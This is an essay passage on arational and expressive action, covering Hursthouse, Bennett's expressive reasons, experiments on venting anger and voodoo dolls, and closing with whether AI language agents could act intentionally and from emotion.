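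This doesn't refute Smith, who never said that the man kicking the door needs a larger goal. A desire to kick this door and a belief that he is kicking it are enough for Smith, and these correspond to a single step of the walk rather than its destination. But Wiegman does show that the kick need not be a spasm even if the man has no larger goal. On his view, behaviour is an action if the agent organises it, and an agent can do this without a coherent grasp of the behaviour's aim. The man organises his kick by judging his distance, shifting his weight and avoiding the glass panel, whatever he thinks the kick is for.

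The account then depends on what it means for an agent to organise something. Sweating is also well organised and serves to cool the body, but the person doesn't organise it. Wiegman doesn't claim to have a full answer. He suggests first asking what makes something a subject with a mind, and then counting as actions the bodily movements that the subject organises.

This seems to give the right result for the door, but some radically displaced behaviour is less clearly the person's own. The speaker waiting outside the lecture room may have straightened his tie four times without noticing. The movement is organised in much the same way as the kick, since his hands find the knot and he would push a scarf aside to reach it. Yet if a colleague asked him why he kept doing that, he might well not know what the colleague meant.

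## Whether these actions are done for expressive reasons

Bennett agrees with Hursthouse that people who act from emotion often have no further end, but he thinks many of them still act for a reason. He argues this from his own experience. A funeral director once asked whether he and his brothers would carry their grandfather's coffin or leave it to the staff. The brothers thought it over and decided to carry it, and Bennett has since wondered what their reasons were.

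Bennett chose the example of the brothers carrying a coffin to bring out how people deliberate about expressing grief. If they can deliberate about it, they must be weighing something, and he suspects that the same thing guides people who don't stop to think. The example may therefore help explain why people kick doors, even though the brothers were calm enough to discuss what they were doing.

### Carrying the coffin

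The brothers may have carried their mother's father only because it was customary. Bennett dismisses this as mere conformity unless something makes the custom worth following. For example, an old ritual may connect the people who perform it with earlier generations. The brothers also thought their mother would want them to carry him, which Bennett counts as a good reason. But they would have done bizarre things for her that day, and this didn't seem bizarre. It seemed right to them as well as to her, and her wish doesn't explain why.

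The brothers may instead have carried the coffin to show the other mourners what their grandfather had meant to them, in the hope of support. Bennett also considers a view drawn from the sociologist Erving Goffman, that they were reassuring people that they could be counted on to behave as expected. Carrying the coffin might also have relieved some of their grief, though if they had only wanted relief, a long run might have worked better. Bennett objects that all these explanations treat carrying the coffin as a means to something else, and as directed at somebody other than the dead man.

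He concludes that one weighty reason for carrying the coffin was to honour their grandfather and do justice to the importance of losing him. He can also say why carrying was a fitting way to do this. It was intimate and tender, and he had never carried his grandfather before. It was the last thing anyone could do for him, at the end of a journey, so it mattered that his family did it and not people they were paying. It also took strength and self-control at a time of strain, because a faltering step could have led to disaster. (Bennett is uneasy that the symbolism depends on an idea of masculinity, and suggests that the act might be more powerful if men and women did it together.)

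Even if none of the other motives was enough on its own, they might have been enough together. But suppose the brothers' mother had already died and nobody else was coming to the funeral. They would have had no expectations to meet and nobody to impress, yet it would probably still have mattered to them who carried the coffin.

### What makes an action fitting

An expressive reason, then, is a reason to act in a way that does justice to the importance of a situation, whether or not the action achieves anything else. Bennett (2022), in *Could There Be Expressive Reasons?*, sets out three claims to which anyone who believes in such reasons is committed:

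1. *Marking.* People have reason to mark some situations that contain significant value or disvalue, independently of any reason to change them.
2. *Expressive adequacy.* There are better and worse ways to mark such a situation.
3. *Symbolism.* An action marks a situation adequately when its symbolic features capture what is important in the situation.

To mark a situation is to set it apart from ordinary events and dwell on it. People mark arrivals and departures, achievements, disasters and wrongs. They can do this without an audience, for instance by thanking someone privately without saying anything to her.

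The second claim is easiest to see when an action fails to express an emotion. Nobody can normally express gratitude by leaving a heap of faeces on a neighbour's doorstep, or joy by moping. Bennett thinks such actions fail because they don't fit the situation. In this respect an expressive action is more like a belief than a desire, since it is meant to match the world rather than change it. He rejects the explanations that these actions have the wrong effect on the agent or that other people will misunderstand them. He thinks the first would make expressive action a self-centred indulgence, and the second would make it a fancy form of communication.

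An action can match a situation by symbolising it. Bennett thinks that expressive actions have a closer connection with what they refer to than a word like "dog" does, which refers to dogs only because English speakers use it that way. Embracing someone who is leaving symbolises that one wants to have her close, and a raised fist symbolises defiance. Bennett takes from the poet Coleridge the idea that the parts of a good symbol belong together, so that changing one would spoil the whole. People can also invent symbols. At the end of the film *Wings of Desire*, two people who have fallen in love finally meet in a bar. The audience expects a kiss, but the woman raises her wine glass in cupped hands, which Bennett thinks captures more of the tenderness of the moment than a kiss would.

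It is hard to say how definite these standards are. People kneel to show respect in church and stand to show it when a judge comes in. A good interpreter could explain why each posture is fitting, but could probably have done so if the customs had been reversed. Bennett allows that culture may settle which symbols are adequate, because the meaning of a touch on the head or the elbow depends on a society's ideas about bodies and social distance. This seems right, but it makes his symbols rather more like words than he suggests.

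Some philosophers doubt that expressive reasons exist. Discussing moral objections to markets, Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argued that a supposedly expressive wrong is either a familiar wrong, such as exploitation, or not convincingly a wrong. Bennett replies that they treat expression as conventional communication, so they haven't considered marking a situation for its own sake. He leaves open whether a deeper theory could justify the practice of marking by its good consequences. Such a justification wouldn't affect his answer to Hursthouse, since the brothers weren't thinking about the social benefits of funerals.

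### Three challenges

In *The Problem of Expressive Action* (2021), Bennett asks why anyone would resist giving reasons for what people do out of emotion. He identifies and names three grounds for this resistance.

According to the *Wrong Explanation Challenge*, citing a reason is the wrong way to explain these actions. If a man kicks his broken-down car because he is going to miss an important engagement, it sounds odd to say that he did it for a reason. He did it because he was angry. Bennett agrees that it would usually be wrong to say that the man was trying to release tension. But an expressive reason isn't a further purpose, so citing one doesn't replace the emotion with a purpose.

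According to the *Redundancy Challenge*, which Bennett takes from Kovach and De Lancey, once we know a person's situation and her emotion, we can explain her action without citing a reason. Bennett answers that "out of grief" can be shorthand for an explanation that mentions expressive reasons. This is a new form of what Hursthouse called a false semantic theory. She found no sensible belief to fill out "she did it out of hatred", but Bennett can fill it out with how the situation looked to Jane and what it seemed to call for.

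That answer works only if emotions involve a sense of what to do, and Bennett thinks that some of them do. Someone can know that he has broken a moral rule without feeling guilty. On Bennett's view, this knowledge becomes guilt when he experiences the situation as calling for a certain response, such as atonement. If so, saying that a man apologised out of guilt already implies that an apology seemed to him the right response. The reason to apologise is also a reason to feel guilty, and a man who apologises with obvious indifference hasn't properly done what he had reason to do.

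But people can act on expressive reasons without emotion. Bennett considers a worshipper who kneels without feeling moved. Her kneeling is expressive of awe without expressing any awe of her own. The expressive reason alone doesn't distinguish her from the worshipper who falls to his knees overcome. Bennett suggests that a person acting out of emotion is more keenly aware of the reason's force. This may account for the emotional worshipper's absorption, but his trembling and haste still need another explanation, and Bennett says he doesn't have a full theory of emotion.

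The *No Further Justification Challenge* is that emotional actions lack the further reasons that ordinary reasoned actions have. A woman turns on the oven to bake a cake, and she is baking it because guests are coming and she wants to be hospitable. But if we ask why an angry man kicked his car, the only answer seems to be that angry people do such things.

Bennett replies with an example from the *Iliad*. After Hector kills Achilles' beloved Patroclus, Achilles kills Hector and drags his body around the walls of Troy while Hector's father watches. We can say a great deal about why Achilles' grief takes this form. He is the son of a goddess and not used to losing, and he experiences this irreversible loss as a defeat that he refuses to accept. So he treats Hector as less than human and keeps Hector's family from giving him the proper rites, as if such a nobody could never have beaten him.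 Patroclus's mother would have grieved too, but we wouldn't expect her to respond this way, because she wouldn't have taken the death as a blow to her pride.

This reading of Achilles is convincing and much richer than "he was in the grip of grief". But we can sometimes give an equally rich reading of a nightmare, and nobody chooses a nightmare for its symbolism. To show that the symbolism guided Achilles, we would also need to know that he was responsive to it, for instance that he would have rejected a quick burial in an unmarked grave as not enough.

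Bennett uses a second condition, which he calls robustness after reflection, against Sartre and Goldie. Sartre thought emotion involves a kind of magical thinking, in which people act as if they could bring about something they know to be impossible. Bennett points out that people who embrace a friend at a parting know exactly what they are doing and still think it the right thing to do. If the embrace rested on a magical denial that the friend was leaving, it should seem foolish to them once they noticed this. The objection is good against Sartre but weaker against Goldie, because a wish in Goldie's sense involves imagining rather than a false belief, and someone can go on imagining something after noticing that she is imagining it.

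### From the funeral to the breakfast table

Bennett thinks many of Hursthouse's examples are spontaneous versions of what he and his brothers did deliberately. To support this, he interprets each action in a way that would explain why someone might choose it if she had time to choose.

He takes Jane to be jealous of Joan, her rival. Eyes are the windows of the soul and part of what makes Joan beautiful, so gouging them out of her picture disfigures her, and perhaps brings her down to Jane's level. The action is a powerful image of how Jane sees her. On this reading, Jane need not have any suppressed desire to actually hurt Joan. This is an advantage over Goldie's appeal to a wish, which doesn't make clear why a woman who no longer wanted to go near her rival might still attack the picture.

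The account also explains why the father on his way to work ruffles his daughter's hair rather than just touching her shoulder. Bennett observes that people ruffle the hair of someone smaller or more junior, and that doing it to an adult stranger would be a moderately serious breach of respect. So the gesture captures both that he fondly looks down on her and that they are close enough for him to invade her space a little. Jumping for joy has a simpler symbolism, in which up stands for power and open possibility and down for resignation.

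On Bennett's account, a father with one arm in his coat can be symbolising something without thinking about it, though this may still seem far-fetched. Bennett compares him to a skilled footballer, who responds to reasons too fast to think about them, and to someone who walks the usual way to work while absorbed in conversation. People learn from childhood which actions suit which situations, and come to use them as fluently as words. The father doesn't have to think of his action as "doing justice to my situation", since people can grasp a reason adequately without grasping it completely.

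The father may show such a grasp in what he would not do. He probably wouldn't ruffle his daughter's hair on the morning of her grandmother's funeral, though he might feel more tenderly towards her than usual. He might hold her hand instead, because ruffling is too light-hearted for the occasion. If so, he is sensitive to the difference between fitting and unfitting ways of showing affection, even if he couldn't explain it.

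But Bennett also says that people may not always, or even often, follow expressive reasons when they perform these actions. They may just have learned that this is the accepted script. He adds that they could later discover the reason behind the script and begin to act on it, or find that the symbolism no longer means anything to them. This is a large concession, because a person who follows a script without seeing its point is like Lancelot campaigning for the rainforest. There may be an expressive reason for what she does, but she isn't doing it for that reason. Hursthouse could accept everything Bennett says about the symbolism of such an action and still call it arational.

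### Kicking the car

The driver who kicks his broken-down car is a harder case. In his paper on the history of these ideas, Bennett grants that it may be unclear why the driver kicks the car, though he does so with control and accuracy. The accuracy shows that the kick is an action, but it doesn't give a reason for it.

The driver doesn't seem to feel that kicking the car is more fitting than shouting at the sky or throwing the keys into a hedge. Kicking is a contemptuous way to treat something, and the car has let him down, so the kick might mark its worthlessness or the size of the disaster, but the other actions would have marked these just as well. Bennett thought that he and his brothers might have regretted letting the staff carry the coffin, whereas a driver who was too tired to kick his car would be very unlikely to feel afterwards that he had failed to do justice to the breakdown.

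The kick doesn't hold up well on reflection either, since many drivers soon feel silly about it. Bennett requires only that *some* expressive actions survive reflection, so he can treat the kick as a bad expression of anger, just as he treats what Achilles did as a bad expression of grief. But Achilles seems to have chosen his action for what it meant, and it is less clear that the driver did. The driver's kick may be better explained by a readiness to attack that had no better target. A man who kicks the statue of a fallen dictator, though, may know very well what he is expressing.

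Bennett never meant the theory to cover everything. He excludes blushing and sweating, and he finds it implausible that frightened people run away to do justice to the danger. He says that fear protects people, while emotions such as grief, guilt, joy and affection pick out what is important to them. Anger isn't on that list, although he discusses angry actions elsewhere. He also accepts other explanations for some cases, and finds the philosopher Jean Hampton's instrumental explanation of spite compelling. She argued that a spiteful person who feels inferior tries to bring others down to his level to feel less alone there.

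Bennett's 2022 paper covers only paradigm cases such as thanking, welcoming, apologising, protesting and mourning, and emotions that are at least partly products of culture. Most of these actions were never very puzzling, and few are on Hursthouse's list. The theory is more secure for ritual actions than for the violent outbursts that made her examples famous.

### Seeing the good from inside the emotion

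Christine Tappolet has a simpler way to preserve the guise of the good. She thinks arational actions involve a conflict between two points of view. A woman who leaps up to touch the leaves on a tree sees something good in leaping while she is joyful, but not when she considers it coldly. She therefore acts on an apparent reason that she ultimately disavows.

This fits people who are ashamed of their outbursts. It fits the father less well, because he could calmly think back that evening on ruffling his daughter's hair and have nothing to disavow. Tappolet also says less than Bennett about what looks good to the person while they feel the emotion.

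In 2024, Salomone-Sehr replied to Tappolet that many of these actions are rational. He argues first that people can act on reasons they are only dimly aware of. In an example Tappolet borrows from Nomy Arpaly, Emily leaves a graduate programme in chemistry because she is restless and bored, though she judges that she ought to finish it. She is responding to the fact that she would be miserable if she stayed, even if she couldn't say so. Salomone-Sehr also argues that expressing an emotion is often good for the person who does it. Whether it brings relief is a question for experiments. A woman who leaps for the leaves, or gives in to the urge to cry, may be dimly aware that doing so is good for her. If that awareness helps explain what she does, she acts for a reason.

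His condition that the inkling must help to explain the action matters because almost anyone can be brought to agree that a good cry helps. It is also the hardest part to establish. The proposal resembles the appeal to a desire for relief that Hursthouse rejected, except that it requires only a faint awareness of the benefit. We would still have to show that the joyful woman would not have jumped without that awareness, and she seems likely to have jumped anyway. Salomone-Sehr doesn't extend the argument to Jane. He thinks her wish to harm Joan through a picture is irrational, and he worries that giving such an unusual case so much prominence could distort the discussion.

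Betzler locates the reason in what the person values. On one of her accounts, emotions are unreflective ways of valuing things, and they help people grasp reasons they have. The emotion moves a person to act, but she typically allows it to and monitors how she acts. This describes the widower's control over himself rather well, since he could put the clothes back in the wardrobe if the doorbell rang. But people also let themselves whistle, and that doesn't show that they whistle for a reason. Whether the widower holds the clothes for a reason depends on whether his grief represents both the value of the woman who wore them and something that counts in favour of holding them.

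On Betzler's account, people act expressively when a change in their circumstances calls their values into question. They are under pressure to revise or reaffirm the outlook by which they identify themselves, and the action helps them do this without becoming divided. A widower whose life revolved around his wife is in that position, but the father at the breakfast table isn't, because nothing that morning has called his love for his daughter into question. Betzler claims to explain only a core class of cases, which seem to be those in which someone has suffered a serious loss or shock.

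### Acting without the guise of the good

All these philosophers look for something the agent sees in favour of the action. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, names Hursthouse, Setiya, Michael Stocker and David Velleman as critics who doubt that there is always such a thing. Kirwin says their doubts arise because people are often messed up and confusing, even to themselves, and act from malice, despair and apathy as well as for sensible reasons.

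Setiya holds that an agent's reason need only explain her action in her own eyes. If so, Jane could say "because I hate her" without claiming that hatred recommends gouging out the eyes in a photograph. This solution is simple, but it doesn't explain why her hatred led her to attack the photograph. According to Metapsychology's review of *Reasons without Rationalism*, Setiya also holds that people have normative reason to do what a person of good character would do. On that view, there could be a good reason to ruffle a child's hair and none to mutilate a photograph, whatever either agent saw in the action at the time.

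Setiya gives a much more everyday example in his newsletter post *On Being Reactive*, where he describes drafting emails at work to protest against a policy or defend a decision. He often has to be made to ask whether sending the email will improve anything, and very often it obviously won't, because it is more likely to annoy people than to persuade them. Replying to readers, he says that he never properly sets himself an end, rather than setting one and failing to pursue it because emotion interferes. He also agrees that "arational" is an unfortunate word for behaviour that may be justified.

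The post bears on Bennett's view, though it isn't a reply to him. Protesting is one of Bennett's paradigm cases, so he could say that the email marks a bad policy as bad and needs no further end. One of Setiya's readers leaves room for something like this by pointing out that people choose their words in conversation according to norms of grammar and relevance, usually without thinking of each word as a means. But an email can follow all the norms of good argument without its author having any reason to send it. Setiya can say what is wrong with the policy, and the question "to what end?" still stops him. The same question wouldn't have stopped Bennett and his brothers from carrying the coffin, even if they had answered that they weren't doing it to any end.

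## What experiments with photographs, dolls and punching bags show

One answer to Setiya's question, "to what end?", is that people lash out to feel better. Psychologists have tested whether lashing out has this effect, often by insulting students and then giving them something to hit. They have also tested whether people care what a photograph or a doll stands for, as Goldie and Bennett suppose, and whether Jane might have the sort of belief that Hursthouse called absurd.

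### Darts and treasured photographs

More than a century ago, anthropologists such as James Frazer described two laws that magical practices seem to follow. According to the law of similarity, an image and the thing it depicts share the same fate, so burning an enemy's effigy makes him suffer. According to the law of contagion, things that have touched each other stay connected. Jane's photograph fits the first law, and the clothes of the widower's wife fit the second.

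In 1986, Paul Rozin, Linda Millman and Carol Nemeroff looked for traces of both laws in educated adults. In one test, people threw darts at pictures of faces less accurately when they liked the person shown. In *Ghosts, UFOs, and Magic* (2007), King, Burton and colleagues had people throw darts at a picture of a baby. How much trouble people had depended on the combination of their mood and their tendency to rely on intuition.

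Bruce Hood and colleagues (2010) had people destroy photographs while measuring their skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. It rose more when the photograph showed an object they treasured. In a later project, described in Hood's 2012 report for the Bial Foundation, people responded emotionally to a video of a beloved object being destroyed, even though they knew the destruction was pretend. He concluded that even scientifically literate adults implicitly hold magical beliefs about objects that matter to them, and that the frontal lobes suppress these beliefs when people have to give a rational answer.

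If Hood is right, Jane may have something like the absurd belief after all. In *For the love of the game*, Ataya, Hood and colleagues go further and claim that adults commonly believe that damaging an object may harm the person it relates to. But most people who show these effects know that such beliefs are false. According to *Head versus heart*, participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologise when they admit they are reluctant to eat chocolate shaped like dog faeces. They don't think the chocolate is faeces, and its appearance is enough to put them off, so it would be odd to say they implicitly believe it is.

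Bennett could explain the darts without appealing to magic. On his view, putting a dart through a picture of a baby's face is a fitting way to express contempt for the baby, and people who feel no contempt may not want to do it. Goldie could say that people throwing the darts can't help imagining the baby being hit. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, but they show that what a picture represents can affect people's aim and how much they sweat, even when they know it is only a picture. This makes it easier to believe that Jane's choice of target matters to her.

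However, these people were reluctant to damage an image of something they liked, whereas Jane is keen to damage an image of someone she hates. *Everyday Magical Powers*, by Pronin, Wegner and colleagues, reports a case closer to Jane's. Participants put a voodoo hex on another person and perceived that they had harmed him, especially if the psychologists had first led them to think evil thoughts about him. But this was a belief about what the hex had already done. To explain Jane's gouging by such a belief, a Humean would have to show that she had it before she started.

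### Pins in a doll

In *The voodoo doll task*, DeWall and colleagues (2013) used the law of similarity to measure aggression. They proposed that people transfer a person's characteristics onto a doll that represents him, so the number of pins they stick in it should indicate how aggressive they feel towards him. They concluded that the task validly measures both passing moods and lasting traits, in several kinds of relationship.

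A measure of aggression is valid if it rises and falls with other signs of aggression. So the result supports the claim that people can take out their aggression towards someone on a doll, which all the philosophers discussed here could accept. It doesn't show whether the person with the pins wishes to stab someone, as Goldie might say, or has a readiness to attack that is directed at a substitute.

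McCarthy and colleagues (2016) adapted the task for 1,081 parents in a series of studies described in Discover magazine. The parents looked at the outline of a person, imagined it was their own child, and thought of a time the child had made them angry. They then said how many pins they would like to stick into the outline to harm or physically punish the child. About 80% chose none. In one of the studies, 196 parents could put real stickers on a paper outline, and again about 80% used none.

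The psychologists also asked some of the parents to explain their choice. Most of those who had used pins mentioned punishment. One wrote that the child should have been spanked, which passes Hursthouse's test for acting for a reason. Another wrote only "Very angry", which is close to Hursthouse's explanation of Jane. But the question had already suggested punishment as a purpose, so some parents may just have repeated it. The instructions in *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment* were even more leading, inviting people to "release this negative energy" by sticking pins in a doll of a scientist.

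The best-known study with dolls is probably *Low glucose relates to greater aggression in married couples*, which Bushman, DeWall and two colleagues published in 2014. According to Ohio State University's *Lashing Out at Your Spouse?* (2014), the researchers gave each member of 107 couples 51 pins and a doll that represented the other. Every evening for 21 days, the participants measured their blood glucose and, alone, stuck pins into the doll, using more the angrier they were with their spouse. They used more pins on evenings when their glucose was lower. Afterwards they played a game in the laboratory in which they believed they could blast their spouse with noise, but their opponent was a computer. Those with lower average glucose chose louder and longer blasts, as did those who had used more pins.

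The researchers explained their result by saying that self-control needs glucose. Lange and Kurzban (2014), in *Sugar levels relate to aggression in couples without supporting the glucose model*, objected that the study never measured self-control and that the evidence that glucose fuels it was already poor. They added that a person's average glucose over three weeks is a lasting trait, which could be associated with aggression for other reasons. Older people, for example, tend to have higher glucose and to be less aggressive. The statistician Andrew Gelman criticized one of the researchers for recommending eating before a difficult conversation, since the study had no data on conversations or hunger. In 2018 he wrote that he had seen no preregistered replication, meaning one with an analysis chosen in advance. Preregistration matters for the noise game because Elson and colleagues (2014)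 got very different results when they applied several published scoring methods to the same data.

A bigger problem for explaining what Jane does is that the researchers had asked people to show how angry they were, which is why Lange and Kurzban describe the pins as a single-item self-report. A wife who sticks in twelve pins may be recording her anger, as she would by circling a number on a form, rather than expressing it. If so, she has an ordinary reason for using twelve pins.

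### Hitting a punching bag

Many people think of anger as a pressure that builds up until they release it. According to catharsis theory, aggressive behaviour releases this pressure. Bushman, in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), traces the theory to Freud and mentions a billboard in Missouri that advised parents to hit a pillow or a wall instead of their children.

Bushman tested the theory on 600 students, half of them men. Each wrote a short essay on abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a note from a fictitious fellow student calling it one of the worst essays they had ever read. Two-thirds of the participants then put on boxing gloves and hit a 70-pound punching bag for as long as they liked. Some of these participants looked at a photograph of the supposed student on a screen and thought about that person, while the others looked at a photograph of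 someone exercising and thought about getting fit. The remaining third sat quietly for two minutes. Bushman measured anger with 15 adjectives, each rated from 1 to 5, and aggression with the noise game.

| Group (200 students each) | Anger, from 15 to 75 | Aggression (overall average is about 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | –0.21 |
| Hit the bag and thought about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
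| Hit the bag and thought about the reader | 29.8 | 0.21 |

The students who thought about the reader while hitting the bag ended up angrier than both other groups, and more aggressive than those who sat quietly. The differences were small to moderate, but catharsis theory predicts differences in the opposite direction. Bushman reports the same pattern for the noise's loudness and duration, which partly answers the worry about scoring.

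Bushman concludes that doing nothing is better than venting. But the group that thought about fitness hit the bag more often than the group that thought about the reader, and was not significantly angrier or more aggressive than the group that did nothing. So people may have stayed angry mostly because they were thinking about the reader. Testing this would require a group that sat quietly and thought about the reader, which the experiment didn't include. The experiment does show that attacking a substitute with the hated person in mind, which is roughly what Jane does, didn't leave people any calmer.

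This result also bears on Tinbergen's overflow model, which suggests that a man who kicks a door should have less anger left afterwards. Bushman cites a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty, who concluded that venting can lower physiological arousal, but only when people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect him to retaliate. Venting at a substitute didn't lower it. So even if people attack a substitute because they can't attack the real target, doing so doesn't seem to have the same effect on them.

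*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants and found that calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. According to ScienceAlert's *Venting Doesn't Reduce Anger, But Something Else Does, Says Study*, most activities that raise arousal didn't reduce anger, and jogging was the most likely to increase it.

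These findings fit Scarantino's view that anger involves a bodily readiness to attack, since calming the body should weaken that readiness. But jogging and cycling aren't attacks on anything, so the review is better evidence about exercise than about expressing anger.

### Revenge on a doll and insults in the bin

Other researchers have found that symbolic acts do make people feel better in some way. In *Righting a wrong* (2018), Liang, Brown and colleagues asked 195 workers in one experiment and 150 business students in another to recall being mistreated by a boss. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, some participants then used virtual pins, pliers and candles on an online doll labelled with the boss's initials. They reported a stronger sense of justice afterwards than participants who had no chance to retaliate.

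The notes that accompany the data suggest that, in the first experiment, the comparison group was supposed to treat the doll as representing no one. If so, the comparison suggests that the doll helped because it stood for the boss. But the notes also mark for exclusion anyone in the retaliation group who didn't retaliate. That left only people willing to torture a doll of their boss, who may have differed from the comparison group to begin with.

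Liang and colleagues measured a sense of justice, and someone could feel that justice had been done and still be furious. The result fits Bennett's view that people act expressively to do justice to a situation, since a person who had marked a wrong in a fitting way might well feel that things had been put right. But it also fits the view that people retaliate on a doll to get that feeling. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know whether people would still want to use the pins if they expected to feel no different.

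In *Examining the effects of perspective taking, taking revenge, and distraction*, DiBlasi (2026) measured anger in 107 students, who wrote for ten minutes about a time when they had wanted revenge. One group then spent ten minutes sticking pins in a virtual doll of the person who had wronged them, and their anger fell from 21.9 to 19.4 on a scale from 15 to 60. Another group instead wrote about the past week's weather, and their anger fell from 19.5 to 16.1.

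So the pins seem to have worked no better than the weather, and perhaps both only let time pass. DiBlasi also couldn't check whether people had used the doll as he asked, and the group sizes in his table add up to 119, though he reports 107 participants. His study is still a useful warning about any study that measures anger before and after a symbolic act without a comparison group.

Kanaya and Kawai (2024), in *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, used a comparison group and got a more encouraging result. They gave people in Japan an insulting comment on a short essay, then three minutes to write down what they thought about it. In the first experiment, with 50 students in the final analysis, half crumpled up their notes and threw them in a bin, while the others put theirs in a folder on the desk. On a scale from 1 to 6, average anger in the group that threw the notes away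 rose from 1.6 to 3.3 after the insult, then fell to 1.9 after they did so. In the group that kept the notes, it fell only from 3.5 to 2.6.

Throwing the paper away also put distance between it and the writers, and this might have been what reduced their anger. So in a second experiment, with 46 people in the final analysis, one group put the paper into a shredder on the desk and the other put it into a transparent box in the same place. The movements and distances were nearly the same, but the shredding group still ended up less angry (2.0 against 2.8). Kanaya and Kawai infer that the anger fell because of what throwing something away means. They compare this to a kind of magical contagion, in which the anger goes with the paper.

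That may be right, but the people with the box also had to look at their angry sentences for another five seconds, while the others watched theirs being shredded. The groups may have differed because keeping the paper maintained anger, not because shredding it removed anger. The evidence is also weaker than the word "eliminated" suggests. The key result, that anger changed differently in the two groups, was statistically significant in both experiments. But Kanaya and Kawai also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These were 1.17 and 1.62, and by their own standard, values between 0.33 and 3 favour neither hypothesis.

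The paper in these experiments also differs from Jane's photograph because it didn't represent the person who had written the insult. The participants were getting rid of their own thoughts about him. This looks more like the widow who finally gives away her husband's clothes than the widower who rolls in his wife's clothes.

### Acting for a relief that may not come

Even if attacking a photograph never makes anyone less angry, Jane could still have attacked it to feel better, acting on a false belief as Galahad does. Advice like that on the Missouri billboard suggests that many people believe venting works, so its failure to bring relief wouldn't refute the explanation that people do it because they want relief.

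To test that explanation, we have to change what people expect. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips did this in 2001 by giving some participants a pill that would supposedly freeze their mood. People who had read that venting works responded more aggressively to an insult than others did, but not if they thought the pill had frozen their mood. Apparently many people were aggressive in order to feel better, and were less so when they thought it wouldn't help.

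These people had a purpose, so their aggression wasn't arational. They were also retaliating against the person who had insulted them, and some of them had just learned that aggression would do them good. Hursthouse can accept all this, but the same pill would be a good test of Jane's motive. If she believed that nothing could change her mood for the next hour and still attacked the eyes in the photograph, she probably wasn't doing it for relief.

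The students in Bushman's punching-bag experiment also rated, just after reading the insult, how much they wanted to do each of ten activities, including hitting the bag, playing solitaire and watching a comedy. Only 6% of the men and 1% of the women put hitting the bag first. This is weak evidence against the views that angry people generally expect venting to help and that anger makes people want to hit whatever is available. But the students may have wanted to hit the person who had insulted them rather than a bag.

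The evidence against venting is a bigger problem for Salomone-Sehr, who thinks that expressing an emotion is often good for us and that we may be dimly aware of this. If hitting things tends to keep people angry, it has less benefit for them to be aware of. But his main examples are crying and leaping for joy, and the experiments on relief are all about anger, so we can't tell from them whether holding the clothes makes the widower feel better.

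It is also doubtful that many of the participants felt a strong emotion. Even the angriest group in Bushman's experiment rated the adjectives about 2 on average, which meant "a little". They also had a good reason to hit the bag, since a psychologist had asked them to. The experiments can show what such actions do to people, but the participants rarely performed them spontaneously.

The one exception appears in a footnote, where Bushman mentions that a man who was hitting the bag and thinking about the other student became so angry that he also punched a hole in the laboratory wall. Nobody had asked him to hit the wall, and Bushman doesn't say whether anyone asked him why he did.

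## What an AI agent would need in order to act arationally

Bushman could take for granted that a man who punches a hole in the wall can be angry, but we would have to ask whether an AI agent can. Most such agents are large language models, programs that generate text one piece at a time, which a developer has connected to tools so that the text can edit files, run commands or send emails. None of Hursthouse's three conditions mentions a body or a brain, so a program could in principle meet them. It would have to do something intentionally, with no end in view, that it would not have done without being in the grip of an emotion.

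### Acting intentionally

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Here, a belief need only represent how things are, and a desire need only represent a state to bring about. A coding agent that tracks which tests a program fails and keeps changing the program to make them pass seems to have both.

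*AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly concludes that a wide range of philosophical theories imply that language agents, which represent things in ordinary sentences, have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception. On this view, a state is a belief only if it plays the role that beliefs play according to scientific psychology. The internal workings of language agents differ so much from those of people that the agents may not have beliefs on this view.

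*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, is more sceptical and finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. It criticises Grindrod's argument that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model produces the words intentionally. A parking ticket also has meaning, though the machine that prints it isn't accusing anyone. So an insult in an AI agent's output could be meaningful without the agent having insulted anyone.

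The question is partly empirical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing beliefs to early language models wasn't necessarily useful, but that highly capable models are coherent enough for such attributions to predict their behaviour well. A sceptic could accept this and still deny that the models believe anything. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, more cautiously describes these systems as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

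Successful prediction is an awkward basis for finding *arational* actions, though. If we regard a system as an agent because we can predict its behavior from its beliefs and desires, an outburst we can't predict that way will look like a lapse in its agency. This problem doesn't arise with Jane, because we were sure she was an agent before we heard about the photograph.

Frankfurt's idea of guidance may help here. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a file, uses the wrong file path, notices the error message and tries again with the right one. The agent seems to be guiding the deletion, whatever caused it to start deleting the file. But a ten-line script can also retry a failed command, so we would still need a reason to think the guidance is the agent's own.

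### Acting for no end, and from emotion

We usually find out whether a person passes Hursthouse's test for acting for a reason by asking her why she acted. An AI agent will answer this question fluently, but its answer may be very weak evidence of why it acted. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate the problem.

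A user asks the model to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The model gives consistent answers and, when the user gives up, names an object that fits them all. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues add that a developer can easily fix this by having the model record an object in hidden notes.

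We could do the same with "why did you delete that file?" If the agent says it wanted to save space, and on the next attempt says it wanted a fresh start, it probably had neither end when it acted. Notes from before the deletion that mention saving space would be better evidence of an end, though they are also generated text. However, finding no end would show only that the deletion meets Hursthouse's second condition, and a program that deletes a file through a fault has no end either.

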